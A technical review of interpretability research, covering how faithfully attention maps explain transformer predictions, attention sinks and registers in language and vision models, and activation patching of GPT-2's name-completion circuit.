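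Averaging attention over heads can also hide the pattern an engineer is looking for. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how a language model responded when told not to say a certain word. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it said the word anyway, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The averaged maps therefore did not help explain the failures, though individual heads may have differed.

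### Leave-one-out scores in BERT

Leave-one-out scores have a clear meaning, but computing them takes one forward pass per word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods that need less computation approximate these scores in BERT models trained on film reviews, using the Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Rollout's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.08 on the short SST sentences and 0.04 on IMDb reviews. Rollout's much better result on verbs may be partly due to the task, in which a single noun usually decides the answer.

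They also compared two transformer versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Binder and colleagues had tested on image classifiers. AttnLRP splits a head's share of the score equally between the attention weights and the value vectors, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and assigns the whole share to the value vectors. On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. This supports the critics of attention maps, because the method that gave the weights no share of the score approximated leave-one-out better. On IMDb, however, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

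Splitting the score in half also makes the result depend on how a programmer writes the computation. For example, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, their product is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12, but if it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

Leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard, though. You et al. also removed several words, starting from either the top or the bottom of each ranking, and measured how much more the prediction worsened when they started from the top. On IMDb, this difference was 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, but only 3.14 for the leave-one-out ranking. A long review may contain many negative words, so removing any one of them changes little. Weak correlations with leave-one-out scores, including those Jain and Wallace reported,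 may therefore partly reflect faults in leave-one-out itself.

### Attention in speech recognition

The dispute began with classifiers, which give one answer for a whole text. One might expect attention to be more informative in speech recognition, because each output word corresponds to a short stretch of sound. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, using models that transcribe or translate English and Italian speech. In these models, an encoder processes the sound, and a decoder writes the text using information it takes from the encoder's output through cross-attention.

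For comparison, the researchers made saliency maps by hiding random parts of the audio 20,000 times and recording how the probabilities for each output token changed. The best cross-attention layers or averages correlated with these maps at about 0.49 to 0.64. Single heads correlated less strongly, and in the first layers the correlation was about 0.1 or 0.2.

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance. This overstates their result, because their percentages are correlations, and a correlation of 0.5 means that one map accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other.

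They also tested whether the encoder caused the mismatch, since it mixes information from different moments before the decoder attends to it. When they hid parts of the encoder's output instead of the sound, the correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. Mixing therefore explains some of the mismatch, as it did in the LSTMs, but some remains even for the vectors that cross-attention weights directly.

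A separate test measured how badly the transcription suffered when the highest-ranked moments of sound were removed. The score was 41.2 for cross-attention, 52.9 for the saliency map reduced to the same time resolution, and 91.3 for the saliency map in full detail, including the pitch of the sound. However, the smallest model produced its transcriptions and attention weights for the test set in about 2.5 minutes, while the saliency maps took about 27 hours. These results fit the moderate position in the dispute, that attention provides partial evidence with little computation. Averaging attention over heads and the later layers makes it more reliable.

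### Comparing explanations with random words

None of the 2019 papers used large language models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradients in seven such models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, measured how much of the prediction remained, and repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of the same size.

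For example, suppose a model gives "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, keeping only the top tokens gives 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. The tokens then preserve

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

of the prediction. If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 per cent. An uninformative explanation would win about half the time.

When the researchers deleted the other tokens, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50 per cent. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. Most were close to 50 per cent, and only two, both for gradients, were below 40. On short film-review sentences, attention did better than gradients in all seven models, the reverse of what Serrano and Smith had found in older classifiers, but its win rates were only 45 to 68 per cent, often little better than chance.

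The result also depended on how the researchers removed the other tokens. Deleting tokens leaves an unnatural fragment, so the researchers tried replacing them with text from other examples. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate fell from 86.4 per cent with deletion to 42.6 per cent with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, it stayed at about 77 per cent. Erasure experiments, including those from 2019, are therefore more convincing when different ways of removing words give the same result.

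Basu and Chakraborty also measured plausibility, which the 2019 papers had left open. On a dataset in which people had marked the words that justify each answer, they compared the win rates with the overlap between the model's top tokens and the marked words. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value in all three models they tested. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* reported a positive correlation, but it studied explanations that models write in words. The new evidence comes from a single dataset, but it gives engineers no reason to trust an attention map more when it highlights the words a person would have chosen.

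## Attention paid to meaningless tokens

In large language models, nearly every position gives much of its attention to the first token of the text, which appears as a vertical stripe at the edge of the attention map. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having this pattern if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, 99 per cent of heads met this test on ordinary text and 91 per cent on random tokens. The first token in a random sequence is no more relevant than the others, so the stripe can't be a sign of relevance.

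### Deleting the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the stripe while trying to make models run on endless text. A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only those of the most recent tokens.

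Caching only the latest tokens fails as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. That is roughly as uncertain as picking at random from 5,158 tokens, so its predictions were useless. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40.

The opening words mattered for their position, not their meaning. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, almost as good as with the original words.

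### Why the weights need somewhere to go

Xiao and colleagues proposed an explanation that starts from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1. The head therefore can't give every token a weight of zero, even when no token holds anything useful for the current position.

Suppose 100 ordinary tokens each have a score of 0 and the first token has a score of 7. Softmax then gives the first token a weight of e⁷/(e⁷ + 100) ≈ 0.92 and each of the others about 0.0008. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Xiao and colleagues call a token that collects surplus attention like this an attention sink.

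Deleting the sink from the cache leaves only the 100 ordinary tokens, so each token's weight rises from 0.0008 to 0.01. The head's output becomes twelve times as large, at a position where it should have been close to zero. Since most heads have a sink, this error occurs in most of them at once.

In a model that predicts the next token, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, which probably makes it the easiest sink to learn. Llama-2-7B seems to use several initial tokens as sinks, since its perplexity was 11.88 with one initial token in the cache, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Xiao and colleagues suspected that it used several because its training texts began at arbitrary points, with no consistent first token. They trained a small model with the same learnable token at the start of every text, and keeping that one token in the cache was then enough.

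Keeping the first four tokens in the cache, along with the latest ones, fixes existing models without further training. With this cache, Llama-2-7B-Chat correctly answered 71 per cent of a long stream of easy science questions, the same as when it got each question separately. It got only 4 per cent right when the cache held just the latest tokens. The fix doesn't give the model a longer memory, because the cache still drops the text in between.

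### Testing the softmax explanation

If this explanation is right, the first token should have a short value vector, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA3-8B. The token's key was also short. Its scores were still high because the key pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries, and a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as their lengths.

They also tested the cause by training models with a sigmoid in place of the softmax. The sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

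*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks can't be solved with softmax attention unless a sink forms. In the task it studies, the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Some heads in trained language models behave similarly. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama-2-7B is active on code but attends to the first token on prose.

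The proof rests on a conflict between the two parts of the task. If ordinary tokens kept a noticeable weight where the output should be zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and the head couldn't output their average at the trigger. The weight therefore has to go to the first token, which the average leaves out. With ReLU attention, where all weights can be zero at once, the same task needs no sink. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position.

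### Multiplying weight by length

An attention map shows a sink as the most important token, although the head takes almost nothing from it. The correction that Kobayashi and colleagues used on BERT applies here too. It follows from writing a head's output at position i as a sum over all tokens j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the token's transformed value vector, so each token contributes a vector of length αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖. The following invented example has three tokens.

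| Token | Weight | Length of f(x) | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 20% |
| "court" | 0.06 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 67% |
| "the" | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 13% |

The weights alone make "court" look negligible, but it contributes more than the other two tokens together.

Earlier researchers had suggested that BERT's heads attend to the separator token when there is nothing for them to collect. The separator's short vectors support this. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones (rank correlation 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length), whereas attention weights hardly depend on frequency. A map of weights alone therefore overstates the contribution of common words as well as sinks. Vector lengths can also mislead, because two long vectors that point in opposite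 directions cancel out.

### Bright spots on empty backgrounds

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. In the image model DINOv2, maps of the class token's attention had bright spots on patches of plain background. The maps from its predecessor, DINO, had no such spots. LOST, an algorithm that finds objects using a model's internal vectors, also worked much worse with DINOv2 than with DINO, so the problem affected more than the attention maps.

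In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that the spots were tokens whose output vectors were about ten times as long as normal. These made up 2.4 per cent of all tokens. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only in the larger models and only after a third of training, and lay on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

The researchers then trained probes on single tokens. The probes correctly predicted position in the image for 42 per cent of normal tokens but only 23 per cent of outliers. They predicted the type of aircraft in a photograph with 17 per cent accuracy from a normal token and 79 per cent from an outlier. The researchers concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image and discards what the patches originally held.

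Probes alone couldn't establish this, so the researchers tested it by training new models with extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and whose outputs are discarded. The long vectors disappeared from the patches and appeared in the registers. One register was enough to clean up the maps, and four added less than 2 per cent to the computation.

Adding registers raised LOST's success rate on a standard set of photographs from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent for DINOv2, and from 11.7 to 27.1 per cent for DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images. For OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which lacked the spots even without registers, although the keys and queries had them. A cleaner attention map therefore doesn't guarantee a better result. Registers have still become common,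 and *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer design, includes four by default.

### Moving the spots without retraining

Registers work only if the model is trained with them, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the components that produce the long vectors. In OpenCLIP, the vectors appeared right after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the class token's attention to them rose immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that network had consistently high activations on the affected patches.

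To test whether these neurons were the cause, the researchers took each neuron's highest activation, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

They then moved the activations to an extra, untrained token outside the image. In DINOv2, this raised LOST's success rate from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for a model trained with registers. When they instead set the neurons to zero in OpenCLIP, its accuracy at classifying images dropped by about 20 per cent, so the model depended on the long vectors even though they were in the wrong place.

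The same edit can hide part of an image from the model. CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, often mistakes an object for the thing named by a misleading word written on it. Moving the long vectors onto the patches with the writing cut the success rate of attacks that use such words from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent. This is further evidence that a patch loses its own content when it becomes an outlier.

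### How GPT-2 produces its sink

The softmax explains why a sink is useful but not how a network makes every position attend to the same token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest GPT-2 model does this.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector. The first layer's feed-forward network gives the vector for position 1 three extremely large coordinates. The keys that later layers compute from this vector align with the query bias, a fixed vector that each head adds to all its queries. Every query therefore gets a high score with the first position, whatever the text.

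The researchers changed one part at a time on 300 film reviews, mathematical problems and pieces of code, and measured the average attention from later tokens to the first position.

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
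| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Like the line-break experiment, the second row shows that the token's identity makes no difference. The last row is a control, which shows that these three coordinates in particular matter. But 45 per cent of the sink remained without the query biases, and 65 per cent without the three coordinates, so something else must contribute too.

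Every part of this circuit is absent from at least one other model that still has sinks. Many models have no query biases, and researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks and in others without position vectors. A fix that targets one part may therefore work in GPT-2 but fail in other models. Removing that part before training may not help either, because training can produce a sink in another way.

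### Replacing the sink with a gate

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, giving them a direct way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token at the current position. In a 15-billion-weight model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

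Variants of the gate show which of its properties matter:

- A gate that could only range from 0.5 to 1, and so could never close, left the share at 45.1 per cent.
- A gate that was the same for every input left it at 36.4 per cent.
- A gate on the value vectors, which depends on the token a head reads from instead of the position it writes to, left it at 29.7 per cent.

The value gate also cut the model's largest activations from about 1,050 to 125, but a large sink remained. This suggests that sinks can exist without very large activations, although the two often occur together.

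Gating also made training more stable. One model diverged at a high learning rate without gates but trained normally with them. On a long-text test at 32,000 tokens, models with and without gates scored almost the same, 79.8 and 79.5. After an adjustment that extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated model scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly to the adjustment, but they haven't shown this directly.

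### One stripe, two computations

The cache experiments treat a sink as inactive, whereas Darcet and colleagues describe it as a store of information about the image. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds in vision transformers. In a no-op sink, the value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast sink, the value vector has a normal length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every position.

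The length of a sink's value vector separates no-op sinks from broadcast sinks because, when a head attends mostly to one token, the other tokens can do little to cancel that token's contribution. Suppose a sink gets 95 per cent of the attention, the head's output is zero and no value vector is longer than 4. The other tokens can then contribute at most 0.05 · 4 = 0.2, so the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21. In the largest DINOv2 model, the no-op sinks were mostly in early and middle layers and the broadcast sinks in deeper ones.

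Fesser and colleagues checked this with two interventions, one on the sink's value vector and one on the attention it receives. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies both to image generators and gives a simple way to change the attention a sink receives. Adding log(0.1) ≈ −2.3 to the sink's score multiplies its weight by 0.1, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

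For no-op sinks, setting the sink's value vector to zero barely changed the final patch vectors. Removing the attention to the sink changed them much more, because that attention then went to other tokens. An engineer who ran only the first test might conclude that the sink could safely be deleted, the same mistake that broke the streaming models.

For broadcast sinks, both changes had large effects. Replacing a sink's value vector with that of a sink from another image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's. These heads therefore broadcast largely the same content for every image. This complicates Darcet and colleagues' account, because image information may be readable from an outlier token even if these heads don't pass it on.

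The distinction also matters when judging a fix. Adding registers moved both kinds of sink to the registers but eliminated neither. In a vision transformer trained with gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Fesser and colleagues then added a separate route for shared information and a penalty on sharing it through attention. Without gates, this reduced broadcast sinks to 0.04 per image but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.2 to 54.9 per cent. With gates, the model had 0.53 broadcast sinks per image and 60.6 per cent accuracy. The number of sinks is therefore a poor measure of a model's quality.

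The maps were still a good starting point. They showed an anomaly nobody had been looking for, and they show which tokens a head can draw on, since a weight of exactly zero rules out any direct transfer. But a no-op sink and a broadcast sink produce the same stripe, and researchers had to change the cache, the neurons and the value vectors to find the cause.

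## Activation patching on a name-completion task in GPT-2

The attention sink experiments tested explanations for a pattern researchers had already seen. Activation patching can also help find an explanation, if the experimenter patches each component in turn and records which ones change the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it to work out how the smallest GPT-2 model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

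A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any that appears twice and output the one that is left. The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 names. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases.

### The patching procedure

To find the heads that matter, the experimenter needs a corrupted input. One option is to end the sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. Both inputs need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The procedure has five steps:

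1. Run the model on the clean input and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the model on the corrupted input and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one head's output with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other head, and average the results over many pairs of inputs.

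These steps describe denoising. For noising, the experimenter swaps the two inputs. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so patching every head separately takes 144 runs per pair. In much larger models, researchers often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects.

The normalised logit difference puts the results on a common scale:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

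A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean input, −3.5 on the corrupted input and 1.4 after the patch, the result is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.7.

A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If it makes the model give both names the same logit, the logit difference is 0 and the normalised result is 0.5, even though the patch restored no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the two answers separately.

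### Tracing the circuit backwards

Changing a head's output also changes everything that later layers compute from it, so ordinary patching can't show whether a head raises the score for "Mary" directly or only influences other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these two effects. Their corrupted inputs contain three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".

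The first run replaces one head's output with its corrupted value, holds all other heads at their clean values, and records the resulting value of a chosen receiver, such as the query vector of a later head. The second run uses the clean input again and changes only the receiver, setting it to the recorded value.

Patching three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, sharply lowered the logit difference when the receiver was the end of the residual stream. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0. The heads' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.59. The researchers passed the vectors of various names through the heads' value and output matrices to check that the heads copy names in general. The input name was among the top five output tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

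The researchers called these heads Name Movers. They then used the Name Movers' queries as the receiver to find the heads that influence them, and continued in this way towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about a token to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
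| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Signal the same repetition, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the Name Movers away from the subject, "John" |
| Name Mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute more when the Name Movers are ablated |

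Patching also helped show what information the S-Inhibition heads pass on. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with other names in the same arrangement lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Using outputs from sentences in which the first two names were swapped lowered it to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. The heads therefore mostly pass on the repeated name's position and, to a lesser extent, which name it is.

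The circuit includes only attention heads. The model still did the task well when the researchers ablated any single feed-forward network after the first layer, but it failed when they ablated all of them at once. Those networks must contribute something the circuit leaves out.

### Noising and denoising

Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the experimenter patches only A.

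| Output | Clean run | Clean run, A corrupted | Corrupted run, A clean | Corrupted run | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (A + B) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An AND gate needs both of its inputs, A and B, so corrupting A alone breaks it, and restoring A alone when both are corrupted doesn't fix it. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so corrupting A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone when both are corrupted fixes it. In a transformer, a head that needs the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and heads that can replace each other behave like an OR gate.

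*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising and denoising both find all the inputs of sums, but only noising finds all the inputs of AND gates and only denoising finds all the inputs of OR gates. Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant components.

Denoising can also make one late component look like the whole circuit. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted input consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, so denoising finds only the neuron, while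 noising finds both components.

### How the metric and the corruption change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, searched for the same circuit by denoising and varied how they corrupted the sentence. In one version, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary". In another, they added random noise to the vector for the second "John", a method other researchers had used to trace where models store facts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's.

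Both versions of activation patching detected only heads that belonged to the circuit, but they missed many others in it. Using the logit difference, both found only one of the three Name Movers. Replacing the name found neither of the two main Duplicate Token heads, while adding noise found one. When they corrupted the first two names instead of the third, almost every variant found all three Name Movers.

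As with the Merkel and Biden prompts, patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. If the clean sentence has the names Mary, John and John, in that order, the experimenter could choose any of these:

| Names in the corrupted input | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer's name and its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer's name but not its position |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | All the names, and none is repeated |

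The second option would hide much of what the S-Inhibition heads do, since they mostly pass on a position, which that option leaves unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring, because these narrow down what each component does. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varied inputs that change everything the circuit is supposed to process.

Another disadvantage of noise is that it seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. The Name Movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58 on clean sentences. After Zhang and Nanda added noise, "Mary" got 0.26 and "John" 0.21, a split that doesn't occur when a name is replaced instead. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 when the corruption was a replaced name, but only to 0.49 when it was noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever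 possible.

The choice of metric matters most for heads that make the right answer less likely. With the replaced name, the model gave "Mary" a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching Negative Name Mover L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to be detected. With three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" was about 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither Negative Name Mover. The logit difference, which has no lower limit, detected both.

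The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose only "Mary" and "John" are possible answers, and a head raises the logit of "Mary" by 2. The probability of "Mary" rises from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent if its logit started 6 below that of "John", but from 27 to 73 per cent if it started 1 below. Metrics such as accuracy are cruder still, because they change only if the head's contribution changes which answer comes first.

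When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. It is unaffected by components that make all names more likely, such as one that detects that a name should come next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses the name-completion task but measures the log-probability of the right answer, which such components do affect.

### Backup heads

The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent when Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, even though these heads write the answer. Path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads now had larger direct effects, and the researchers named eight of these Backup Name Movers. The Negative Name Movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and L10H7 began to increase it.

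Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without it. When they ablated an attention layer while the model was completing a factual sentence, a later attention layer contributed more, and later feed-forward layers suppressed the answer less. The compensation was only about 70 per cent, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, so ablating a component usually still has a visible effect.

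Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared how much a head adds directly to the logit of the right token with how far that logit falls when they replace the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model made up for the other 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so replacing the head's output raised the right token's logit.

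Perhaps 30 per cent of this repair requires no other head to change what it does. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything else counts for more. If the head added d to the logit and its replacement adds nothing, the logit changes by

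(S/S′ − 1) · logit − (S/S′) · d.

If the logit is 15, the head's contribution is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

### Interaction effects

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive an exact relation between noising and denoising. Write Y(r, h) for the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on input r and the patched head has its activation from input h, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Then

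noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

and it follows that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model has the clean input. For the AND gate, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1, and for the OR gate, it is 0 = 1 − 1. Real heads can have any value. The researchers measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of inputs, using three unrelated names as the corruption. The table shows the average effects of five heads.

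| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L7H9 | S-Inhibition | +0.197 | +0.794 | +0.991 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

The Name Mover L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head but ranks twelfth by noising. An engineer who relied on noising would conclude that L9H6, another Name Mover, makes the model worse.

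Denoising misses different heads, such as L5H5, which ranks second under noising but has almost no denoising effect. The head helps signal which position holds the repeated name. Restoring that signal in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol doesn't help, because the sentence doesn't contain "Mary" for a Name Mover to copy.

The interaction is small when the two inputs produce similar activations, and it is zero when the later layers respond linearly to the change. The noising and denoising rankings therefore agreed well when the corruption only swapped the names (rank correlation 0.919), but much less when it used three unrelated names (0.509). In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the correlation for unrelated names was just 0.15.

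Even with close agreement, the search can miss relevant heads. All four Induction heads ranked outside the top 26 under noising with swapped names. Good results on artificial test models don't rule this out. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 such programs.

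They also measured each backup head's effect with and without the Name Movers. The noising effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they ablated the Name Movers, as expected of a backup. L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10, which resemble Name Movers in what they attend to and copy, had about the same effect either way. These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who measured direct effects and used a different ablation. Still, the label "backup" doesn't fit all eight heads equally well.

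Groups of heads interact too. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Ablating all the heads caused the smaller drop in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual sentences can't explain the result. If the logit difference starts near 3.56, ablating the circuit takes it to about −1.2, so the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name. Ablating those heads as well brings it back to about zero, where the model has no preference. When the circuit is intact, the remaining heads are useful, and ablating only them lowers the logit difference by 1.44.

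### Scores for a whole circuit

To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes details of which names appeared but keeps the information that a name should come next. The circuit alone reached a logit difference of 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

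A high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A smaller set of 13 heads, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the whole circuit did. Omitting heads that lower the score can offset the loss of heads that raise it. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or by group, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

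The score also depends on seemingly minor details of the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit in several ways. Scores fell when they used activations from single corrupted sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every token position instead of leaving the circuit's own positions intact. Scores rose when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent, while other versions produced scores below 0.

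The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average by the model's, which here gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. On real data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

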